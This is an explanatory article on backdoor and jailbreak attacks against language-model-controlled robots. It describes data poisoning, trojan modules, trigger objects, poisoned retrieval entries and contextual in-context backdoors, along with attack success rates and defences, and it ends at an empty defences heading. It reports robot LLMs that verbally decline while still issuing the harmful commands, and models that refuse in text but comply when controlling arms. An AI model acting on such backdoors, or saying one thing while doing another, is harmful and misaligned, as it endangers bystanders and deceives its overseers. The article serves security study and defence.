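# Backdoor Attacks on Robots Controlled by Language Models

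## How language models control robots and what a backdoor is

In a backdoor attack, an attacker sabotages a robot before it starts work by hiding a rule in the model, data or software that controls it. The robot does its job normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a certain object on the table or a certain word in an instruction, and then follows the hidden rule instead.

As tests, researchers have built such backdoors into robots that run on the same kinds of models as chatbots. A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text, while a vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. An engineer has to connect the model to the robot, and how they do so largely determines where a backdoor can be placed. Roboticists call whatever maps a robot's inputs to its actions a "policy", which may be a single model or several programs run in sequence.

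### A chain of modules

*TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides a modular policy into planning, seeing and moving. In one of its test tasks, a robot arm must put a piece of fruit on a plate. An LLM receives the instruction and breaks it into steps the arm can perform, roughly "grasp the fruit", "move to the plate" and "let go". It also passes the names "fruit" and "plate" to a VLM, which uses them and a camera image to return the position of each object. An action module then calls ready-made functions for grasping, moving and placing, using those positions.

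In their laboratory, the planner was GPT-4-turbo, a commercial model, and the arm was a six-jointed UR3e. Since the LLM and the VLM are general-purpose products, an owner can build such a robot without training a model. A short piece of text passes between the planner and the VLM, and changing this text changes what the arm picks up.

The planner can also write a program instead of a list of steps. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had an LLM write short Python scripts that call an object detector and movement functions. A script can contain a loop, such as "keep moving right until the detector finds the apple", which a fixed menu of skills doesn't easily allow. Many systems also add feedback. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the LLM receives the outcome of each action, so it can detect a failure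 and revise the plan.

### One model from camera to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the chain by mapping camera images and an instruction directly to movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced the best-known open example, which has seven billion parameters.

Given the same instruction about the fruit, OpenVLA uses an image encoder to turn the current camera picture into numerical features. A small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model outputs seven numbers. Three of them move the gripper in space, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Because language models output tokens (units of text) rather than measurements, OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each number into 256 steps and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to represent them. The arm makes its small movement, the camera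 takes another picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that each cycle uses a single image and no earlier history. The system produces no written plan or list of objects that a person could inspect.

The model learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often under a person's remote control. Each moment of a recording pairs an image and an instruction with the movement that followed. In a method called behaviour cloning, training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded movement more probable. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recordings in a collection pooled by many laboratories. Most users could not repeat this training, so they download the finished base model and fine-tune it on a smaller set of recordings from their own robot, often by training only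 a small set of added weights, known as an adapter or LoRA.

Current systems often combine the two designs. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, studied robots in which a VLM breaks a long task into short commands and a VLA carries out each one. Because the VLM is slow and expensive to run, they recommend consulting it only every four to eight seconds. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a reasoning model with a VLA in a similar way. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra operated arms, humanoids and a wheeled robot with its weights unchanged. On benchmarks that supplied demonstrations, the model studied them beforehand and wrote notes and code to consult during the task. In one arrangement, it also corrected the movements proposed by a VLA called π0.5 before the robot made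 them, which raised success rates but required considerable computing. VLAs therefore remain in use underneath the newer models, and π0.5 is one of the VLAs that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) backdoored in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*.

### What makes something a backdoor

Backdoor attacks are older than these robots. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the risk to people who download a neural network or pay someone else to train one. They trained a detector of American traffic signs that behaved normally unless a sign carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With the sticker, it classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs, its average accuracy was 87.1% to 90.2%, depending on which sticker it was trained to respond to, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. A buyer who tested it on ordinary signs would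 therefore have had little reason to reject it. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then retrained part of the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. This weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The sticker lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% in a network that had never had a backdoor.

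For robots, Wang and colleagues turn the idea into two conditions. Let $T$ be the instruction, $I$ the camera image, $S_a$ the proper sequence of actions and $S_b$ the attacker's sequence. Write $\pi'$ for the backdoored policy and $\mathcal{A}$ for the operation that adds the trigger. Then

$$\Pr[\pi'(T,I)\neq S_a]\le\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[\pi'(\mathcal{A}(T,I))=S_b]\ge\gamma,$$

where $\sigma$ is a small number and $\gamma$ a large one. In words, the robot rarely departs from its task when the trigger is absent, and usually does what the attacker chose when the trigger is present.

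The definition is loose because it fixes no values for $\sigma$ and $\gamma$. Taken literally, it also requires too high a success rate, since the real arm in the same experiments completed only 59% of its tasks without a backdoor. In practice, researchers check whether the clean success rate stays close to its level before the attack. The condition on $S_b$ describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the action. An untargeted attack only has to make the task fail.

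An attacker who controls training can aim at both conditions at once. The standard objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathcal{A}(x)),y_t)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $f_\theta(x)$ is its output on input $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the output moves away from the desired one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The term before the plus sign is ordinary training on clean inputs with their correct outputs $y$. The term after it uses inputs with the trigger added and penalises any output other than the attacker's, $y_t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered examples count. At zero there is no backdoor, and if it is very high the model may perform worse on clean inputs. For a VLA, $x$ is an image with an instruction, $y$ is the recorded movement,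 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that movement.

An attacker who can only add recordings to someone else's dataset cannot set $\lambda$ directly. The victim's training averages over the whole dataset, so the weight depends on the poisoning rate $\alpha$, the share of examples that the attacker altered or added. If every example counts equally, the weight is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 4% of the examples, which gives a weight of about 0.04. Such a small weight can be enough because clean data don't contain the trigger, so the model can learn a response to it with little loss in its other performance. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

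### Where a backdoor gets in, and what sets it off

The most studied way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Demonstrations come from many contributors, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that nobody may have vetted them. An attacker can also publish a base model with a backdoor already in it, since anyone can publish a model and a user who fine-tunes it inherits any backdoor in its weights. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) concerns backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning. Adapters, which are smaller files, carry the same risk, and a fine-tuning service can unknowingly produce a backdoored adapter if a customer's recordings contain poisoned data.

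An attacker can put a backdoor in a modular robot without training any of the robot's own models. One way is to hide a conditional instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives a model before the user's request. An attacker who assembles the robot's software can also insert an extra module between two legitimate ones. Gu and colleagues considered a similar attack on image classifiers, in which a separate network detects the trigger, but set it aside because the customer normally specifies the network's structure. A robot, however, may combine several models from different suppliers, and Wang and colleagues argue that one more module would not attract much attention.

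Triggers vary as much. Some are words in the instruction. Others are physical objects, such as a mug or a coloured block, and a planner can also respond to a whole scene or situation. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger was the starting position of the robot arm's joints, so there was nothing unusual to see or read. To use a word as the trigger, an attacker needs some influence over what people say to the robot, while an object only needs to be put within the camera's view. Combining two kinds of trigger does not necessarily help the attacker. In *AttackVLA*, a word alone produced the chosen behaviour in 66.7% of trials on average, an object alone in 46.2%, and both together in 58.4%.

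### Why a robot is not a chatbot with arms

A filter or a reader can still stop the bad text that a backdoored chatbot produces, but no filter can undo a robot's movement. A robot's output is also harder to judge in advance, because a check on the words alone misses dangers that depend on the robot's surroundings. Huang and colleagues observe in their survey that "move forward" is harmless in an open room but dangerous next to a cliff or a person.

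The robot also acts repeatedly, each time on a new camera view, so an object that stays on the table can influence every movement. This helps an attacker who only wants to ruin a task, since one badly timed release of the gripper may be enough. But the repetition makes it harder to get the robot to carry out a different task. Once the arm leaves its normal path, the camera shows situations that clean training did not cover in the same way, and the model has to keep producing the attacker's movement in each of them until the substitute task is done. In *Sparse Poison*, Huang and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty, and add that at low poisoning rates the far more numerous clean examples interfere with learning the new path.

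Some VLAs, such as π0, predict a sequence of movements from a single image and carry out the whole sequence before using another image. If a fault starts during the sequence, the robot doesn't correct it until the next image.

### What a success rate counts

Studies of backdoors report an attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the attack works when the trigger is present. They define "works" so differently that a percentage without its definition is close to useless, as these results show. The *AttackVLA* results are all for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten varied tasks from the simulated tabletop benchmark LIBERO.

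| What counts as success | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails its proper task | 96–100% | Li and colleagues, *AttackVLA* |
| The arm stays static throughout | 100% | Li and colleagues, *AttackVLA* |
| The robot performs a whole sequence that the attacker chose | 19.2% | Li and colleagues, *AttackVLA* |
| One model in the chain gives the attacker's output | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
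| The real arm performs the attacker's action | 44% | Wang and colleagues |

The attack with 19.2% attempted something much harder than the attacks in the upper rows, and the robot had to reproduce the chosen sequence exactly to pass the test. Comparing it with those rows therefore doesn't show that it is a poor attack.

Counting failures is also flawed, as *AttackVLA* acknowledges, because robots sometimes fail without a trigger. In one of the study's runs, SpatialVLA, another open model, completed only 19% of the LIBERO-10 tasks with no trigger present, so a plain count of failures would already give that policy a score of 81%. *BadVLA* (2025) corrects for this by comparing the attacked policy with an unattacked one.

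The last two rows describe the same attack at different points in the chain. When test images contained the trigger, the malicious module altered the list of objects every time. The VLM then had to find the wrong object and the arm had to handle it. This succeeded 44% of the time on average across four VLMs, with rates ranging from 0% to 83%. The module's figure measures only a model's text output, so it is fairly weak evidence of what the arm will do.

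### Backdoors in the ordinary sense

In computer security, a backdoor usually means a concealed way into a system, such as a hidden account or a program that accepts commands over the network. On a robot, it could let someone steer the machine live or watch through its cameras. A model backdoor gives no such access. The attacker doesn't have to be connected or nearby when the trigger appears, and a bystander can set it off by accident by putting the right mug on the table. A model backdoor also differs from a jailbreak, which is an input someone writes during use to get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

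Checks designed for hostile code can easily miss a model backdoor. Liang and colleagues screened their LLM's programs for import statements and for commands that would run arbitrary code. A program that drops the fruit in the bin would pass because it contains neither. The module inserted in *TrojanRobot* is a borderline case, since it is extra software that a careful code review might find. But its effect still depends on what is in the camera's view, and it opens no outside connection.

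## Jailbreaking a robot in use, and how a backdoor differs

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* that a jailbreak targets a robot already in use and leaves its underlying model unchanged. A chatbot jailbreak only has to produce forbidden text, but a robot jailbreak must also produce a working command, one that calls functions the robot has and suits the room it is in. Many prompts that fool chatbots don't produce such commands, and in 2024 two research groups developed attacks specifically for robots.

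### Two attacks from 2024

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. One LLM proposes an instruction and the robot's LLM responds. Two more LLMs score the response, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could execute it. The program uses the scores to improve its next attempt and stops after at most ten rounds.

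For each of three systems, they chose seven harmful actions, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each action five times.

| System | What the attacker could reach | Direct requests that worked | RoboPAIR attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving LLM from Nvidia | Everything, including the weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The LLM, its system prompt and the system's design, but not the low-level controllers | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
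| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that uses GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The three perfect scores measure different things. Dolphins received short video clips and wrote driving plans, so no car moved. The Go2 robot dog had to carry out the movements, but some of them were harmless in themselves. To "deliver a bomb", the dog walked forward one metre and sat down. That trial shows the LLM accepted a task it usually refused, but it is weak evidence of how much damage the dog could do. In a more worrying separate test, the researchers got the dog to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it.

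The attack on the Go2 also took more preparation than "voice commands only" suggests. The researchers first got the dog to reveal its system prompt, ran the search on OpenAI's models with that prompt, and then spoke the results to the dog through its phone app. But an attacker could have skipped the search, since simpler attacks that the researchers wrote by hand worked in 30 to 35 of the 35 trials on every system. Robey and colleagues therefore suggested that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs".

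In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the robot's model and can only talk to it. They wrote 277 harmful requests, ranging from physical harm to fraud, and tested five LLMs. GPT-4-turbo produced the harmful action for 25% of the requests when they asked directly, and for 65% to 83% when they used one of their three attacks. They also tried a sample of the requests on real robot arms, a UR3e and a smaller myCobot, with 35 trials per attack. The arms carried out the harmful command in 69% of trials on average, compared with 23% for direct requests.

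One of the three attacks exploits a mismatch between what the robot says and what it does. In these systems, the LLM returns a spoken reply and a list of function calls together. Zhang and colleagues found that it could apologise and decline a movement in the reply while still listing the calls to perform it, so a listener would think the robot had refused. Existing chatbot jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain requests, averaging 1% to 14%. The researchers attribute this to the jailbreak prompts conflicting with the system prompt, which tells the LLM to act as a robot.

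### Tests on newer models

The LLMs in those experiments are now several generations old, and Robey and colleagues informed the manufacturers before publishing, so the results describe robots as they were in 2024. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, repeated both attacks in a household simulator, using GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 as planners. With GPT-4o and no added protection, RoboPAIR caused the intended harm in 50% of cases and the BadRobot attacks in 32% to 55%. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot's actions achieved the harmful result. The same robot completed only 65% of its safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it could not carry out the task.

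Frontier models from autumn 2026 often obey dangerous instructions without any jailbreak. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot and made little or no attempt to deceive them. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% when the models controlled a simulated robot by looking at camera images and choosing gripper positions. Six of the models then controlled the physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

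Only one of the five tasks, stabbing an object that turns out to be a doll, sounds violent. The others are dangerous because of what an object is. For example, "Put the can on the burner" is dangerous because the can holds compressed air. A model that complies may therefore have missed the hazard, and in the 174 real trials where a model complied with this task, its output never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. But missing information can't explain all of the compliance. When the researchers listed the objects and asked for the robot's plan in text, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. When the models had the same list and controlled the simulated robot, they never refused it. Each task had only one wording, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other requests.

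*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers more models and has a similar result. On average, 72 LLMs complied with 54.4% of 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot. The study suggests that structured commands may be part of the cause, because models that reliably refuse in free text do so less often when they must answer in a fixed format. These two studies show that an attacker may not need a jailbreak, though they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

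The word "jailbreak" fits VLAs less well, because a model that has only learned to imitate demonstrations has no learned refusal to overcome. Researchers have still applied jailbreak techniques to VLAs, as Li and colleagues note in their survey of VLA safety. Taheri and colleagues describe an attack that steers the robot to movements the attacker chose by adding a string of tokens to an instruction, without mentioning harm. *JailWAM* (2026) extends jailbreak tests to world action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as how the robot should move.

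### One arm, one command

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Collapse*, the retitled revision of *TrojanRobot*, tested backdoors on the same type of arm and with the same planner that Zhang and colleagues used for jailbreaks. One task was "Put the rubbish in the bin". An attacker might want the robot to put the rubbish in somebody's lunch instead.

To jailbreak the robot, an attacker has to ask for this in a form that the planner will accept. A backdoor attacker instead supplies a software module beforehand. When the owner later gives the usual command and a yellow CD is in view, the module replaces "bin" with "lunch" in the text sent to the VLM.

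| | Jailbreak | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While the robot is in use | Before the robot goes into service |
| What access the attacker needs | A way to give the robot instructions | Control over something that goes into the robot, in this case a module |
| Who supplies the activating input | The attacker | The owner gives the command, and anyone may have put the CD there |
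| Whether that input looks abnormal | Often, because the request is odd or openly harmful | No, both the command and the CD are ordinary |
| What the user sees | A robot obeying an instruction the user did not give, unless the user is the attacker | A robot that accepts the right command and then does the wrong thing |
| What repairs the fault | Better safety training, a guardrail, or limits on who can command the robot | Finding and replacing the compromised part |

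The owner could easily mistake the backdoor for a vision error, since the real arm failed at about four tasks in ten even without a backdoor. The owner would also notice little difference in the arm's speed. Wang and colleagues timed the rubbish task at 9.8 seconds on the clean system and 9.9 to 10.7 seconds when a trigger was present.

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only for actions that the model would otherwise refuse, but a backdoor can cause actions that no model would have a reason to refuse. One example is putting a part in the wrong box, which could do serious damage in a factory or a pharmacy.

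Repairs are harder to compare because the way to remove a backdoor depends on where it is. If the owner finds that it is in a malicious module, they can remove the module. A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to remove, and Huang and colleagues note in their survey of LLM-controlled robots that doing so takes costly retraining or targeted unlearning. Ending a conversation clears a jailbreaker's instructions, but the same instructions may work again in a new conversation.

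The row on abnormal inputs has exceptions for both jailbreaks and backdoors. Another *BadRobot* attack rewords a harmful goal as everyday steps, so the request may look ordinary. Some backdoors respond to rare or invented words that would stand out in a household command. Wang and colleagues chose physical objects as triggers partly because filters can catch suspicious text more easily.

### Why refusals and filters can miss a backdoor

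Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests. A filter, or guardrail, is a separate check on the request, the plan or each action. Both can reduce jailbreaks, but they often have drawbacks, such as blocking safe requests. In the simulator tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, five jailbreaks caused harm in 48% of cases on average when GPT-4o had no guardrail. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter that in this setup read only the instruction, lowered this to 20% and wrongly blocked about 3% of safe requests. RoboSafe, which checks every action just before the robot makes it, lowered it to 6% but blocked 91% of safe requests, which makes the robot practically useless. More selective designs may do better. Taheri and colleagues built a system that refuses the harmful parts of an instruction and carries out the rest. No attack succeeded on their two test sets, and the robot completed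 99% of the tasks in one and 84% in the other.

In the rubbish example, checking the request or the plan would not detect the attack. The request is harmless, so the planner should accept it, and a plan checker should approve the plan to grasp the rubbish, move to the bin and let go. The module changes the destination afterwards, in the text on its way to the VLM. If the backdoor were in the planner's own weights, more refusal training would probably not help, because that training uses harmful requests and "Put the rubbish in the bin" is harmless. The developer would have to know about the CD to include it in the training examples.

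Giving the filter the camera image may not help. Llama Guard missed 40% of the jailbreaks when given only the instruction, and 54% when also given an image. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes the filter more likely to label a jailbreak "safe". They did not test backdoors, but there is no obvious reason such a filter would flag a trigger that is itself an ordinary household object.

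A check near the end of the chain is more likely to work because it examines what the robot is about to do, whatever the cause. It could stop an arm from moving a knife towards a person even if every earlier step looked harmless. To stop the robot from putting rubbish in a lunch, however, it would need to identify which object the arm is really heading for and recognise that rubbish doesn't belong in a lunch. If it gets that information from the compromised part of the system, it may approve the movement.

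### Where the two kinds of attack overlap

With a backdoor, the attacker does not have to talk to the robot, but the trigger still has to appear. If the trigger is a rare object, someone may have to go to the site and place it in view, which can be harder than speaking to the robot or sending it a command through an app. The attacker can wait for a common trigger to appear by chance, but then cannot choose the moment, and frequent activation would make the owner suspicious. An attacker who wants to cause harm at a particular time in a particular room may find a jailbreak more practical.

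Interfering with a robot's inputs during use can also look like a backdoor trigger. Huang and colleagues use "prompt injection" for a broad group of such attacks, including false voice commands, altered camera images and tampering with the traffic between a robot and an LLM in the cloud. In these attacks, the false input itself misleads the robot. The yellow CD, by contrast, contains no instruction and would have no special effect on an identical arm without the malicious module.

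The hardest case to classify is a hidden rule in the system prompt. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) introduced the idea for customised chatbots, where a provider writes the instructions and other people use the result. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) considers a provider who keeps those instructions confidential from customers. Wang and colleagues used a system prompt to create one version of their robot module. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) put a hidden rule in the system prompt of a simulated robot's controller.

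Such an attack resembles a jailbreak because it leaves the weights unchanged and relies on the model following written instructions. It is still a backdoor, since the attacker plants the rule before deployment and the user who sets it off may be innocent. Refusal training is more likely to help here than in the rubbish example, because the model reads the malicious rule as text and could decline to follow it. But the rule in *Silent Sabotage* was an instruction to stop, which a model is unlikely to refuse. An owner who can see the prompt might fix the problem by deleting a sentence. But in that study's scenario, the supplier is the attacker, and the owner can reach the controller only through the supplier's online interface.

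## Backdoors in the model that plans: BALD, contextual backdoors and BEAT

If an attacker trains a hidden rule into the weights of the model that plans, the owner cannot remove it by finding and deleting a sentence in the prompt. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) planted such backdoors in LLMs that make decisions for cars and household robots. Their paper, *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, calls this set of attacks BALD.

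In this threat model, the attacker fine-tunes a general LLM for a robot task, adds the backdoor, and publishes the result on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Robot builders have a reason to download it because general LLMs did poorly on these tasks. GPT-3.5 picked the right lane in 69% of highway tests before fine-tuning and in all of them after fine-tuning on clean data. Since the attacker runs the training, they can set the poisoning rate as high as they like, provided the model still does its ordinary work well.

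The BALD attacks targeted GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-7B and PaLM2 on two driving tasks. In HighwayEnv, a simple simulator, the model reads the number of seconds until a collision in each lane and should choose the lane with the most time. The backdoor makes it choose the wrong lane. The second task uses nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real cars. GPT-4 wrote a description of each scene, and the model had to decide whether to accelerate, slow down, change lane or carry on. The backdoor makes the car accelerate towards an obstacle. BALD was also tested on a GPT model in VirtualHome, a simulated house in which the LLM writes a short program for each chore. The attacker's goal was to make the program put a knife on the bed.

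### A word in the request

BALD's simplest trigger is a rare phrase in the text that reaches the planner. The attacker picks a phrase that has no effect on an unmodified model, then trains the model to treat it as a reason for the wrong decision. The attack succeeded every time on all three models and all three tasks. On the driving tasks, clean accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below that of a cleanly fine-tuned model. A poisoning rate of 7.5% was enough to achieve nearly 100% success on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2.

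A user is unlikely to say the phrase by chance, so Jiao and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the running system and can insert it by editing the planner's input. An attacker with that much access could probably do a lot of damage without a backdoor.

### A scene in front of the camera

In BALD, a separate program describes the surroundings in text, which becomes part of the planner's prompt. The planner receives no images. If a grey bin stands in the road, the words "grey bin" reach the LLM without anyone typing them. The attacker can train the model to react to the description of a bin, then put a real bin in the road or wait for somebody else to do so. They need no access to the robot's software while it runs.

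A scene is harder to learn as a trigger than a phrase because many other scenes resemble it. When Jiao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to accelerate at grey bins, it did so in 94% of the tests with a grey bin, but also in 96% of near misses, such as a blue bin or a grey mailbox. They then added near misses to the training data, labelled with the correct decision. This cut the false alarms but also reduced attack success to 18%. They got better results by making the model begin its reasoning by stating whether the scene met a made-up rule about grey bins, and reason differently depending on the answer. Attack success was then 78%, with false alarms in 12% of near misses.

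This fix has a weakness, because the backdoored model writes the made-up rule into its reasoning each time, and anyone who read it would find it very odd. A program that monitored the planner's reasoning might catch the attack fairly easily, but the study didn't test this defence.

### A phrase in a retrieved document

Many planners use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a database for the entries most similar to the current situation and adds them to the prompt. For example, a driving system might retrieve notes on how it handled a similar junction.

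BALD uses this to deliver the trigger phrase. The attacker trains the model to obey the phrase when it appears in a retrieved example, and adds a few entries containing it to the database. Each entry describes a particular scene and is otherwise accurate. When the car meets a similar scene, the search finds the entry, the phrase enters the prompt and the backdoor activates. The attacker doesn't have to change the user's request, but must compromise both the model and the database. They can then target a new scene by adding another entry, without retraining the model.

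The table gives the range across the three models on the driving tasks. Attack success is how often the model chose the attacker's decision, and the figures in brackets are for models with clean fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Access needed while the system runs | Attack success, highway | Attack success, street | Clean accuracy, highway | Clean accuracy, street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the request | The planner's input | 100% | 100% | 97–100% (99–100%) | 72–74% (70–74%) |
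| Scene | None, but someone must create the scene | 74–100% | 36–86% | 78–94% (99–100%) | 64–70% (70–74%) |
| Phrase in a document | The database | 95–100% | 35.5% | 98–100% (97–100%) | 66–80% (66–84%) |

The study's abstract reports that the scene attack succeeded 65% to 90% of the time, but this range excludes its best and worst results, both from PaLM2. On the highway, the trigger always activated PaLM2's backdoor, but so did 42% of the scenes that only resembled the trigger. On the street, the backdoor almost never activated falsely, but it also failed to activate for most triggers. The scene attack also lowered GPT-3.5's clean accuracy on the highway by 22 points, which a careful buyer might notice.

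The attack through documents succeeded 35.5% of the time because the search often missed the poisoned entry. The attack always worked when the system retrieved the entry, but the entry described a grey bin and was too similar to other street scenes to come up reliably. On the highway, the entry described a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, and the system found it nearly every time. An attacker therefore has to choose between a distinctive scene that the search will find and a common one that the car is likely to encounter.

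In the household tests, the trigger phrase made the model put a knife on the bed every time, whether the phrase came from the request or a document. The scene trigger, which was any chore involving the kitchen, worked in 85% of cases. Asked to put a dish in the sink, the model wrote a program that put the dish in the sink, then fetched a knife and laid it on the bed. Six of the ten standard test chores involved the kitchen, so the researchers had to make a new set of chores to measure performance without the trigger. An owner would probably discover such a common trigger on the first day.

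### Defences against BALD

ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place, cut the phrase attack's success rate on the street task from 100% to 24% when it removed ten words per prompt. Clean accuracy fell from 74% to 64%, and each decision took nearly eight times as long. The filter did almost nothing against the scene attack, which still succeeded 76% of the time, because "grey bin" is ordinary in a description of a street.

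For the document attack, Jiao and colleagues added harmless examples to the prompt alongside the poisoned one. With two harmless examples, PaLM2 mostly stopped following the poisoned one, but GPT-3.5 still followed it almost every time even with ten.

They also tested further training as a defense against the phrase attack on the highway task. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered attack success from 100% to 58%. Training on triggered inputs with correct answers lowered it to zero, but a defender can do this only if they already know the trigger.

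### Contextual backdoors: poisoned examples and flawed code

All of BALD's attacks change the model's weights. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned the examples in the prompt. They targeted LLMs that write robot programs, as in *Code as Policies*. A developer shows such an LLM a few instructions, each with a finished program, and the LLM imitates these examples when given a new instruction, a process called in-context learning.

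The attacker supplies the examples, some of them poisoned, and a function for the robot's software library. The function has an innocent name, such as one for slowing down. The poisoned examples teach the LLM to call it whenever an instruction contains a certain kind of word. The function then checks the camera's view for a certain object and runs the harmful action only if the object is there.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this in their survey of LLM-controlled robots with a car that is told to stop in front of a bus but accelerates if a dog is in view. Their version omits the word "slowly" from the original instruction, which is to go forward slowly and stop before the bus. That word makes the LLM write the flawed program.

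| | No dog in view | Dog in view |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction without "slowly" | The LLM writes a clean program and the car stops at the bus | The LLM writes a clean program and the car stops at the bus |
| Instruction with "slowly" | The program calls the attacker's function, but the car still stops at the bus | The function turns the car towards the dog and accelerates |

A developer who tests the program on an empty road will therefore find nothing wrong. The user doesn't have to say the exact word either. In tests with a small vehicle, the trained words worked 90% to 100% of the time, and the unfamiliar words "tardily" and "slower" worked 75% and 85%.

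Liu and colleagues used two LLMs to refine the poisoned examples. One judged the programs that a set of examples produced, and the other reworded the examples to improve the result. In an image-reasoning test, the refined examples succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for randomly selected ones.

This is partly an ordinary software attack, since the harmful instructions are in conventional code. An attacker who can supply a library function could hide the check for a dog in a function that the robot always uses, without poisoning any examples. Poisoned examples add a second condition, which makes the flaw harder to find by testing. Conventional code can also do things that a backdoor in a model's weights cannot. In one variant, the function sent camera pictures containing faces to the attacker, which worked in 90% of trials.

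In VirtualHome, the attack targeted a planner called ProgPrompt. The triggers were common words such as "put" and "give" together with a blue mobile phone on the coffee table, and the attack was meant to make the robot throw the phone away. It succeeded in 82.5% of cases. The LLM also wrote flawed programs for 7.5% of requests that contained no trigger word. Clean success fell only slightly, from 18% to 16%, but the planner rarely succeeded even before the attack. On VoxPoser, a system for simulated robot arms, the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time and clean success fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

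These rates seem to conflict with the results in BALD, where Jiao and colleagues tested BadChain, an earlier attack that also relies on malicious examples in the prompt. BadChain succeeded in only 6% to 48% of driving tests, and they concluded that attacking the examples is much less effective than attacking the fine-tuning. But the models they tested had already learned the task through fine-tuning, whereas Liu and colleagues attacked general models that had to learn it from the examples and were therefore likely to follow them more closely.

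If that explanation is right, models that are better at learning from examples may be easier to attack this way. Liu and colleagues found some sign of this. Among the three LLMs they compared, Gemini had the highest attack success rate, 94.3%, and the highest share of flawed programs when no trigger word was present, 19%. Newer general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra also learn robot tasks from demonstrations without changes to their weights, but nobody in these studies tested a model of that generation.

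### Trials on real vehicles

Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on a physical robot. They used GPT-3.5 to write programs for a JetBot, a small wheeled robot, on an indoor model road, with a picture of a dog in a helmet beside the lane as the visual cue. The robot failed in 90% to 100% of runs with the picture present, depending on the task. It also failed in 20% to 25% of runs without the picture, so the backdoor accounts for somewhat less than the full 90% to 100%.

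The other trial is more convincing. A full-size test vehicle on a closed road was told to go straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. It stopped correctly in all ten runs without the picture of the dog, but hit the box in eight of the ten runs with an A4-sized copy in place. In the two runs where the attack failed, the camera system did not recognise the picture because of the distance and angle. In three of the collisions, the car began to brake, but only in the last half second.

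### Defences against contextual backdoors

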